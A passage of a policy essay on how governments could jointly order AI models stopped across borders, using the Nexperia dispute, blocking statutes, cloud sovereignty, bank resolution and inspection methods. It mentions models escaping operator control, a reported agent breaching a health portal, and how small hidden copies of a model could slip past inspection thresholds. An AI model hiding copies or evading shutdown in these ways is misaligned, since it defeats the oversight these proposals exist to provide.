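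On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law. He did so because, according to his letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025), Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, was moving money, technology and equipment to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. The order let the minister block decisions of that kind. It did not restrict ordinary production or exports at any of Nexperia's factories worldwide.

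The next day several Nexperia executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and transferred control of all but one of the shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its majority of the votes. The judges acted in the interests of Nexperia and its business, much as the Paris court had done for Fruehauf-France. They say the minister's order played no role in their decision.

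China responded on 4 October by requiring licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Nexperia makes its silicon wafers mostly in Germany and Britain and ships them to factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines, which cut them into chips, package them and test them. Customers soon ran short of chips, and some had to halt production.

Two weeks later the Chinese unit told its staff to follow only its own instructions. Its statement, quoted in The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*, said employees had the right to refuse any outside instruction that the unit's legal representative had not authorised, "even if transmitted via Outlook, Teams, etc". In China, a company's legal representative can bind it by signing for it, and an owner who wants to replace that person must register the change with the authorities. The unit also refused to carry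 out the dismissal of a sales executive, saying this would break Chinese company and labour law, according to 3DTested's *Nexperia China snubs Dutch HQ amid spat that threatens automotive production*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, when China had begun to approve exports again. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in force, and on 11 February 2026 (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia*, 2026) the judges ordered a formal investigation. They noted a rift had opened between the Chinese divisions and the European and Southeast Asian ones.

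The Chinese unit said that headquarters disabled the computer accounts of every employee in China at 7:02 pm on Tuesday 3 March. Caixin Global's *Nexperia disables China staff accounts as control dispute escalates* (2026) reports that staff lost access to Office 365 and to SAP, the software that managed orders and production. Headquarters called the unit's claims misleading. According to Roos's *Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production* (2026), headquarters said that the unit had itself been separating its computer systems since late 2025.

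The interruption was short, whoever was to blame. By Friday the Chinese unit said most operations had resumed (Reuters' *Nexperia China unit says most operations have resumed*). By the end of August it had its own new SAP system and held all the data, according to a Wingtech filing reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). The unit has also been testing Chinese wafers to replace the European ones. These claims come from one party to a lawsuit, but headquarters agrees that it does not control the Chinese companies.

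Courts in both countries have since issued conflicting orders. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of the company. The Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets, including stakes in five Chinese companies that nobody may sell or restructure until August 2029 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). In early November Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for $2 billion. A Dutch court also protected Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

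On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw its May claims in China and not to enforce a new Chinese ruling. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* puts the possible penalties at up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

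The court-appointed managers have proposed a split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese operations and outside investors would take a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected the proposal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. In mid-November, each side still held the part of the company in its own country.

An AI company could split faster than Nexperia did. Nexperia's Chinese factories needed European wafers, and its European customers needed the Chinese factories. If Tarn Services has the weights, the servers and competent engineers, it can keep the model running the next day without anything from Tarn. But Nexperia's Chinese unit also had a powerful owner and a government on its side, and a subsidiary with neither has much less reason to defy its headquarters.

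### Laws that forbid obedience

A host state can pass a blocking statute, which forbids local companies in advance to obey certain foreign orders. The best-known is the European Union's Regulation 2271/96, adopted in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. People and companies in the EU may not comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws, and anyone who suffers a loss because of them can claim damages. A company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying a listed law can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

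In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland supplied telephone lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, just after the United States renewed its sanctions on the bank, the company ended the contracts early without giving a reason. Its parent group, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its turnover in the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a Hamburg court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the regulation.

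The Court ruled in December 2021 that the ban on compliance applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with the sanctions, it must prove that it had another motive. If it can't, a judge may cancel the termination, unless doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses. The judge should also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission first. A firm with a large American business may therefore be able to have its termination upheld, but it can't be certain of this.

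As it stands, the regulation would not cover an American AI emergency order, because its annex lists neither the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used in June, nor any AI statute. The Commission can add laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran. That change took about two months from adoption to entry into force, longer than the whole Fable 5 episode. The regulation protects trade between the EU and other countries, so it is also a poor fit for a service that a subsidiary runs in Frankfurt for a hospital in Munich.

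China adopted two such instruments in 2021. Under the Commerce Ministry's rules, issued that January, Chinese companies must report a foreign measure that unjustifiably stops them from dealing normally with a third country. The ministry can then forbid them to comply with it. A company formed in China counts as Chinese even if its parent is American. If a US order made Tarn's Shanghai subsidiary stop serving customers in Brazil, the rules could apply. They fit less well if the order cuts off customers in China, because no third country is involved.

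The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader in this respect. It forbids any organisation or individual to carry out, or help carry out, another state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organisations, and it lets the victims sue. Wingtech's complaint in Dongguan describes the conduct of Nexperia's executives, who were following Dutch measures in a Dutch company, in almost the same words. Tarn's directors in A could face a similar claim if Tarn has assets in China that a court could seize.

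Whether an AI order counts as discriminatory would depend heavily on its wording. An order that stops a dangerous model for everyone, including the issuing state's own citizens, is hard to call discriminatory. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic is easier to describe that way because it barred only foreigners. But Chinese officials and judges would decide, and they may not interpret an American safety order generously.

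Blocking statutes are also less effective for hosted services than for local copies. B can forbid the staff of Tarn Services to shut down a server, but it can't use the same law to make Tarn's engineers in A keep answering requests from B.

### China and the sale of Manus

A company can also try to get out of a state's reach by moving. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users, in March 2025. That summer the business became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

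Founders and investors had hoped that a move like this would keep both Beijing and Washington out of their business. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, notes that the practice is nicknamed "Singapore-washing". Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale in January 2026, looking for breaches of export control and technology transfer laws. In March they barred two co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the sale, although Meta had already completed it and built the technology into some of its products.

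Many observers doubted that the order would have much practical effect. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* cites a Financial Times source who thought the order was mainly a warning against similar deals, because completed deals are hard to reverse. Meta complied anyway. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase.

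China had no authority over Manus as a Singapore company and no direct power over Meta's managers in California. Even after Manus moved its legal home, though, China could still act against two of its founders, who were on Chinese territory, and against Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers, which amounts to billions of dollars a year.

The Manus case is only partly a guide to emergency orders, because China was undoing a change of ownership and most users could keep using the product throughout. More than three months passed between the order and the company's return to independence. A government that needed a model stopped by evening could put the same pressure on founders or relatives, but it couldn't count on results that quickly. Unlike a fine, an exit ban used to put pressure on a foreign company also takes away the freedom of people whom no court has convicted.

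### Clouds built to resist foreign orders

American cloud companies have begun to set up European subsidiaries that could, in theory, keep operating against orders from the United States. Amazon runs its European Sovereign Cloud through a separate German company. According to Chavez, Amazon is moving from staffing the cloud with EU residents to staffing it only with EU citizens. The cloud is meant to work even if it loses its connection to the rest of Amazon, and its European staff have access to a copy of the source code.

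This design helps protect the system from an American order because the engineers live under European law and can run it without passwords or equipment from Seattle. The managers are less protected. The German company is a GmbH, so unless its articles provide otherwise, Amazon as the owner can give them binding instructions or replace them. They could refuse an instruction that broke German or EU law, but no law in force today clearly forbids them to follow an American order to stop an AI model. Such a law would protect European customers more than the managers' nationality does.

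A European partner taking over a Microsoft service, using the copy of Microsoft's code in Switzerland, would need servers, trained staff and the legal right to use the code. For an AI service, it would also need the model's weights. If these belong to another developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, Microsoft may have no right to leave a copy behind.

Chavez argues that, under all such structures, the United States keeps power over services that depend on American inputs. Even a European-owned service may run on American chips, software, models and updates, and a sanctions order overrides the provider's contractual promises. But he says these structures do make a cutoff harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it.

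The Nexperia dispute partly tests this reply. Headquarters controlled, or had until recently controlled, the wafers, the software accounts and the global sales network. Losing the accounts disrupted the Chinese subsidiary for days. The subsidiary took about six months to replace the system behind them, and was still working to replace the wafers in the autumn. Headquarters' control over inputs hurt the subsidiary, but too slowly to make it obey.

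The timing would differ for a model. Tarn Services could run its copy for months without an update, so withholding updates is a poor way to stop it in an emergency. Withdrawing engineers may work sooner. If the only ones who understand the system are on loan from Tarn, they can fly home the next morning, and the remaining staff may be unable to repair the first serious fault.

### When an order to a subsidiary works

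Orders work best when the subsidiary never had the weights. Many foreign subsidiaries of technology companies are sales offices that sign up customers, send invoices and answer questions. If Tarn Services is one of these, its directors can't keep the model running by objecting, because Tarn runs it on servers in A and can shut it down there. B could seize the office and its bank account, but not the model.

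If Tarn Services runs its own copy, Tarn can still keep control by encrypting the weights and issuing short-lived keys, as a developer might with outside partners. Tarn would have to set this up before handing over the weights. Because Tarn could then stop the model, B may refuse to let hospitals or ministries depend on the service, and Tarn would lose some sales.

Without such a key, whether a foreign subsidiary complies depends largely on what its directors are told. A Dutch or French director who shuts down a profitable service needs a reason that a local court would later accept. Evidence that the model is attacking hospitals would be more than enough. In June Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. A foreign board that had only that evidence, and whose customers were threatening to sue, could reasonably decide to wait. A government that wants foreign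 subsidiaries to comply therefore has to share more of what it knows, some of which may be secret.

If the subsidiary can't pay its staff or electricity bill without monthly transfers from its parent in A, it won't hold out for long unless B's government or a local investor funds it. Wingtech had reason to back Nexperia's Chinese unit because it was fighting to keep the whole company. Few AI subsidiaries will have another owner with a similar reason to support them.

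The host state can remove most of these obstacles by giving the same order itself. If B's regulator tells Tarn Services to stop the model, the directors no longer have to choose between two governments, the engineers have a local duty to comply, and customers will find it harder to win damages for the lost service. B's police can enter the data centre if anyone refuses. B can do this only if it has its own legal power to stop a model and trusts A's evidence enough to use that power the same day.

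## How several states could issue and carry out an order together

Tarn Services, the subsidiary in country B, will most readily stop running its copy of the model if B's own regulator orders it to. The regulator can do that on the day A asks only if the two governments have already settled what counts as an emergency, whom to call, who decides, and what B's officials may lawfully do with A's order. No group of states has such an arrangement for AI. But governments cooperate at short notice over failing banks, disease outbreaks and cybercrime, and several proposals for AI borrow from fields like these.

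### A shared trigger

Suppose an AI agent disrupts a hospital network and 20 patients die. That is enough for an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but it may not meet the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold. If state A had the first law and state B the second, both could accept the same evidence, yet only A could issue an order.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, set out four questions for deciding whether an outbreak concerns other countries. Is its effect on public health serious? Is it unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad? Is there a significant risk that other states will restrict travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

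In an AI version, officials could ask whether a model has escaped its operator's control, whether it is harming an essential service, whether copies or victims are in more than one country, and whether the developer cannot stop it alone. Two yes answers would be a reasonable threshold for a phone call. An order to shut down a service that hospitals use should require more, such as logs or test results that officials in another country can examine for themselves.

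The health approach works less well when the danger is what an AI model could do. Laboratories in Lagos and Lima can identify the same virus with the same test, but no test for a dangerous AI ability is as settled. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. Its members have run joint tests to make their methods more comparable, and in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network can't order anyone to stop a model, and China isn't a member.

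The United Nations General Assembly created two broader bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy. It could help states agree on which questions to ask, but because it reports yearly, it can't answer those questions during an attack.

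### Warning other governments

Under the health regulations, every state keeps an office that the WHO can contact at any hour, and a government must send its notification within 24 hours of assessing an event. The WHO can also use reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, which matters because a government may prefer to stay quiet. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a government reports an AI incident, its companies could likewise lose foreign customers.

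The 24-hour deadline is too long for AI. In that time, the 10-gigabit link from the earlier example could carry about 100 copies of Tarn's model. Governments also can't pass on information that companies haven't yet reported to them. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days when a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

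At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on their own alert channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

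On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the channel was operating yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

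Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither of the two accounts cited here includes a commitment to stop an AI model. Bessent said they agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the more general Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

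Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what the channel should carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites or other systems in either country. Australia has already reported a cross-border case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

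Triolo's threshold seems better for an alert because it gives the other government a chance to act before anyone is hurt. But it would lead to many more calls, and each would reveal something about a company's systems. He also points out that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report, and probably technical staff dedicated to the channel.

### Who decides, and how quickly

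The closest model for dividing the decision between home and host states comes from banking. When the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, its London arm ran out of money because it relied on cash from New York, and national authorities looked after creditors in their own countries. The next year the G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board, which has since written standards for dealing with failing international banks.

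Under those standards, a bank's home authority and its main host authorities form a crisis management group while the bank is still healthy. They agree on a plan and what information to share. The home authority normally leads if the bank fails, but a host can act alone if the home authority does nothing or ignores the host's interests. Large foreign subsidiaries also have debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares, so a host isn't relying only on a promise of help from abroad.

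A similar group for Tarn's model would include A, B and any other state where the weights are stored or hospitals depend on the service. Its plan would list every known copy and the person able to stop each one. B could require Tarn to keep an older, safer version of the model ready for B's hospitals, as the equivalent of the debt held locally.

The banking arrangements had a hard test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse was failing. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan with American and British officials, but over a weekend they chose to arrange a takeover by UBS instead. A later Financial Stability Board review supported the international framework but raised legal problems, including the effect of American securities law on plans to turn a foreign bank's bonds into shares. An AI plan should therefore offer several measures, and lawyers should look for conflicts between the states' laws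 before an emergency.

Bank authorities can also act over a weekend while markets are closed, but AI authorities won't have that pause, because AI agents keep working. After regulators in California closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, the Bank of England had until the markets opened on Monday to find a buyer for the failed bank's British subsidiary.

The most detailed draft treaty for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

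The United States and China would initially make up the treaty's Executive Council. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto a decision by the treaty's technical body. But in an urgent case the head of that body could immediately tighten the limits on training, on unmonitored groups of chips or on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body could also order a pause in a monitored training run that showed worrying abilities.

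Having an official act first and governments confirm later suits an emergency well. The vetoes are less suitable, because one member could cancel an urgent measure that affects its own companies. They also give two states great power over everyone else's AI. The draft is designed mainly to prevent new models while people go on using existing ones, so it would need a separate power to stop a model that is already running.

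For a running model, a better rule would let any member order a short stop within its own territory, say for 72 hours, and ask the others to do the same. No member would then have to wait for a vote before protecting its own hospitals. A longer stop would need the agreement of the home state and the affected host states.

### Giving a foreign order legal effect

B's regulator can act on A's order only if B's law allows it. Lawyers call it recognition when a state decides to give a foreign order legal effect on its own territory. Bank law provides for both automatic and discretionary recognition.

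When a European Union member state reorganises a bank based there, its measures take effect in every other member state without further formalities. This is very fast, but it works because the members share banking rules and a court. A state would be taking a large risk if it let another state switch off services in its hospitals on the same terms.

When another country takes action over a failing bank, the Bank of England decides case by case, with the Treasury's approval, whether to recognise that action in full, in part or not at all. It can refuse, for example, if recognition would harm financial stability in the United Kingdom or if the action treats British creditors worse than others.

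This version would work well for AI. B's law could give its regulator two hours to check that A's order names a model, expires on a fixed date, comes with evidence and treats users in B no worse than users in A. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic would fail the last test, because it barred foreigners but not Americans from using the models. The regulator could also recognise only part of an order, stopping the model for everyone except hospitals that have no substitute.

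B can achieve the same result without any law on recognition if its regulator has its own power to stop a model. The regulator treats A's order as information and issues a matching one. The difference matters mostly in court, where a judge hearing a claim by a customer of Tarn Services will ask whether B's regulator had enough evidence of its own.

A third approach lets state A send an order directly to a company in state B. The CLOUD Act permits executive agreements that allow this for data, and the United States has such agreements in force with the United Kingdom and Australia. Chavez considers them an example of reciprocal rules between trusted governments. If British police want messages from an account with an American company, they can get an order under British law and send it directly to the company. The agreement removes the American legal barrier that would otherwise stop the company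 from handing over the messages, so no American judge has to approve the request.

The investigation must concern a serious crime, and a British order can't target an American or anyone in the United States. The company can object, and if the two governments can't resolve the objection, the American government can decide that the agreement doesn't cover the order. The statute also requires the partner country to protect privacy and civil liberties, and gives Congress 180 days to block a new agreement.

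A direct order would suit some AI measures, such as closing a named attacker's account or preserving an agent's logs, but it would suit a complete shutdown much less well. British police can ask for one suspect's messages and leave Americans' accounts alone, but they couldn't shut down a shared model to stop one suspect without affecting everyone else who uses it. A decision with such wide effects should go through the host state's regulator. The conditions on civil liberties make an agreement between the United States and China very unlikely, so those two governments would have to rely on matching orders.

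### Carrying out the order

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave dealings with companies to each country's own regulators. It argues that domestic regulators can respond quickly to violations, and that states with leading laboratories will worry less about losing secrets if an international body doesn't inspect those laboratories. In an emergency, a more basic reason is that local police, unlike foreign police, can lawfully enter a data centre.

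The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires each member to keep a contact point that police in other member states can reach at any hour. Through this contact point, state A can ask state B to preserve data on a server before a suspect deletes it. B must then keep the data for at least 60 days while A prepares a formal request. Preserving a file doesn't interrupt anyone's service, so B can agree to it more readily than to a shutdown. In an AI emergency, B could preserve the model's weights and logs at once while its regulator considers whether to stop the model.

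Police in several countries have also worked together to shut down harmful software. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to other criminals. The police then used those servers to send the infected machines an update that would remove the software in April. This is a close precedent for stopping a rogue AI agent that depends on a few servers. But the police had prepared the operation in advance, and Emotet was back by November.

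Rehearsals would shorten the preparation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that states develop and test emergency response plans under the treaty. A useful drill would start at night, without warning, and end only when an engineer in B had stopped a test copy of the model. It would show whether the phone numbers and passwords in the plan still worked.

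### What inspectors can and cannot detect

After A and B announce that they have stopped a model or a training run, each will want evidence that the other has done so. That evidence is much easier to get for a training run than for a small running copy of a model.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size, power use and other traces. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. Their draft would require owners to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site, where inspectors could monitor it.

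Inspectors at a declared site could check what its chips are doing by rerunning a random sample of the jobs the operator declares. If the operator declares that a chip spent an hour answering questions but the rerun takes 10 minutes, the operator would have to explain the other 50. Slow network cables between chips would also hinder training, which requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does.

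These methods work better against large projects because a random sample is more likely to include a chip used for forbidden work when more chips are used for it. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is secretly using 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden training run. Inspectors examine 300 chips chosen at random and always recognise forbidden work. The chance that they miss every offending chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so they have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run.

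If the country is hiding only a copy of Tarn's model on one server with eight chips, the same 300 inspections have about a 0.24 per cent chance of finding it. To reach 95 per cent, the inspectors would have to examine about 312,000 chips. Both figures assume that the server is at a declared site, and its owner has good reason to keep it elsewhere.

Under the institute's draft, the owner wouldn't have to declare it. The draft counts a cluster as large if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the combined total of those 16 chips. Tarn's server in the earlier example has eight chips with 1,128 gigabytes in total. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, the server is below both limits and can still run the complete trillion-weight model.

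Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training, so the exemption is sensible for its main purpose. Scher and colleagues accept that it is much harder to verify that no one is using AI dangerously than to verify that no one is training new models. They also accept that states can't keep people from using models whose weights are already public, though states could prevent large modifications of them.

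Large projects may also become harder to detect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. The draft therefore also bans some research into more efficient training. Such a ban would be far more intrusive than an emergency order.

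*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. They draw on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and information from people such as whistleblowers. If a state defeats one, another may still catch it. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. For the next few years, a joint order would depend heavily on inspectors, intelligence services and employees willing to talk.

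### Ending the order

Under the health regulations, the WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it renews them. Urgent changes under the institute's draft last 30 days. Both rules put the burden on the people who want to continue a restriction, which helps keep emergency measures from outlasting their cause. Three months is too long for a hosted model that a developer can repair in a week, so the first order should last only days.

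Recognition should normally end when the original order does. Otherwise, A could restore the model on Monday while users in B had to wait until Friday for no safety reason. B should also be able to withdraw recognition earlier if A's evidence proves weak. A could be required to show test results from an institute in another member state before renewing an order. That requirement would have helped in the June dispute over Fable 5.

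Access may have to return in stages. Chavez reports that after the June order, G7 leaders discussed a channel for trusted partners that would restore access for vetted allies and companies. If states negotiated the list of partners beforehand, hospitals and security teams in B could be on it from the first day instead of waiting for A to choose them.

### States that stay out

If countries A and B agree on all this but country C does not, a data centre in C could attract customers that want to avoid a joint order. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, dealt with a similar problem through trade. Its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside the treaty, and later banned exports to them. A state that stayed out but followed the rules could be exempt. Richer members also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes, and every UN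 member has now joined.

Trager and colleagues propose a comparable rule for AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum standards, and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. International bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering already work in much the same way. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export AI chips to it.

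A stricter version would require each country to write these trade restrictions into its own law before being certified. Punishing an offender normally takes a joint decision, and each state hopes others will bear the burden. If the restrictions apply automatically, states have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

Certification works too slowly to stop a model the same day. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that Trager and colleagues use as one of their templates, placed the United Arab Emirates under increased monitoring in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after reforms. Pressure that takes two years can help get a country to pass an emergency law, appoint a contact point and hold drills, but it comes too late to make that country obey a particular order.

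The trade rules also fit chips better than models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chemicals or servers, but model weights can cross a border over the internet, and nobody can easily tell whether a supplier used a forbidden model to design a washing machine. Scher and colleagues concentrate on chips. Their draft would normally bar members from selling chips to countries outside the treaty, and they suggest that members could also cut those countries off from rented chips and hosted models if necessary.

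Even the Montreal Protocol had violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. States could not use air measurements to find a hidden copy of a model.

### One incident in three countries

In this invented case, Tarn hosts its model in state A, Tarn Services runs a second copy in state B, and a small company in state C sells access to a leaked copy on one server. A and B have agreed to recognise each other's orders. C has joined only the alert channel. One night, criminals use agents built on all three copies to attack hospitals. The hours in the table start when the first hospital loses its records.

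| Hour | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hospitals notice nothing | Two hospitals lose access to patient records | The leaked copy is running |
| 2 | Duty officer receives B's alert | Cyber agency traces part of the attack to Tarn Services and sends an alert | Duty officer receives B's alert |
| 3 | Tarn closes suspicious accounts | Tarn Services does the same | Police begin looking for a local link |
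| 4 | Attackers open new accounts; A orders Tarn to stop all agent functions for 72 hours | Regulator receives the order and Tarn's logs | Police receive the address of the server |
| 5 | Tarn has complied | Regulator recognises the order, and hospitals that use the agents switch to an older version | Prosecutors ask a judge for a warrant |
| 6 | Hospitals block traffic from the server in C | Tarn Services has complied | The judge asks for more evidence |
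| 12 | Tarn tests a repair | Investigators examine the preserved logs | The judge signs, and police disconnect the server |
| 76 | The order lapses unless A renews it | Recognition lapses with it | Police keep the server under C's criminal law |

The engineers need only minutes to stop the agents. Tracing the attack and convincing the judge in C take most of the time. C has no law on AI emergencies, so the judge has to treat the server as evidence of an ordinary crime. Judges in most countries could do the same, because hacking hospitals is illegal almost everywhere. If the company in C were only running the model, and A feared what customers might do with it later, the judge would probably refuse.

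C's police might also refuse to help, perhaps because officials are protecting the criminals. A and B could continue to block traffic from the server, warn hospitals about the method of attack and restrict supplies to the data centre. These measures would allow time for repairs but would not end the danger, because the attackers could move to another address.

### Will states cooperate, and will it be enough?

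A state may promise to stop and then carry on, hoping to gain while its rivals wait. The temptation depends on what the states have agreed to stop. A state would gain very little by ignoring a three-day suspension of one faulty model, but far more by secretly continuing during the decades-long halt to all advanced training that Scher and colleagues propose. They recommend that each side verify compliance with its own inspectors and intelligence services instead of relying on trust.

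Trade penalties are unlikely to solve this for the two largest powers, the United States and China, because other countries could do little to punish them and both governments are competing hard. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that present relations allow. A realistic start would be for allies to recognize each other's orders, and for Washington and Beijing to promise only to warn each other about systems that have escaped control.

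Governments can't negotiate a treaty in an emergency, but they can agree beforehand on the form of an order, the evidence required and the grounds for refusal. In the invented case, A and B had done this and needed only an hour to recognise the order, while C needed seven hours to find its own legal basis. A joint system should still leave each state free to act first on its own territory, because cooperation would slow the response if A had to wait for B's consent before stopping Tarn's model at home.

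Hidden copies remain the most serious weakness. Nobody in the example checked whether the company in C had put a second copy on a portable drive, and the inspections described above would be very unlikely to find one. If cloud providers in all three countries refuse to run the model, whoever has the drive must buy or borrow a server. That makes a large service hard to hide, but a small group could still attack again.

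## Keeping a shared system from becoming a monopoly

A hidden copy of Tarn's model would be harder to run if only licensed companies could operate AI servers, if they kept them in a few known data centres, and if every chip reported its location. But the measures that make an emergency order effective also concentrate power. Whoever grants the licences can refuse one to a rival, and a government that can stop any model in an emergency can also threaten to stop one during a tariff dispute.

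### Three kinds of monopoly

One danger is a monopoly over the shutdown decision, where a single government can stop a model that other countries depend on and nobody can overrule it. The US Commerce Department came close to this with Fable 5 in June 2026, although it owned neither the model nor the servers.

A monopoly over compute can cut a hospital off from every AI model. If Tarn's government stops the model a hospital uses, the hospital can switch to another developer's, unless the region's only cloud company refuses to serve it. The machines may also belong to a company that voters can't remove.

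A law or treaty can create a third monopoly, over the right to build advanced models, by allowing only certain laboratories to train them. Those laboratories would decide what the most capable models can do, what they cost and whom they serve.

A country can be protected from one kind of monopoly and still be subject to another. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not give any laboratory an exclusive right to build advanced models, because its limit on training would apply to everyone. But the United States and China would each have a veto, which would leave those two countries in control of the restrictions.

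### Concentration among companies

Cloud computing is already concentrated in a few companies. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. In Europe, three non-EU firms hold over 70 per cent of the cloud market, according to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

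Chipmaking is even more concentrated. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In July 2024 TSMC made about 90 per cent of advanced chips, according to *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). These figures are two years old, and China has been trying hard to catch up.

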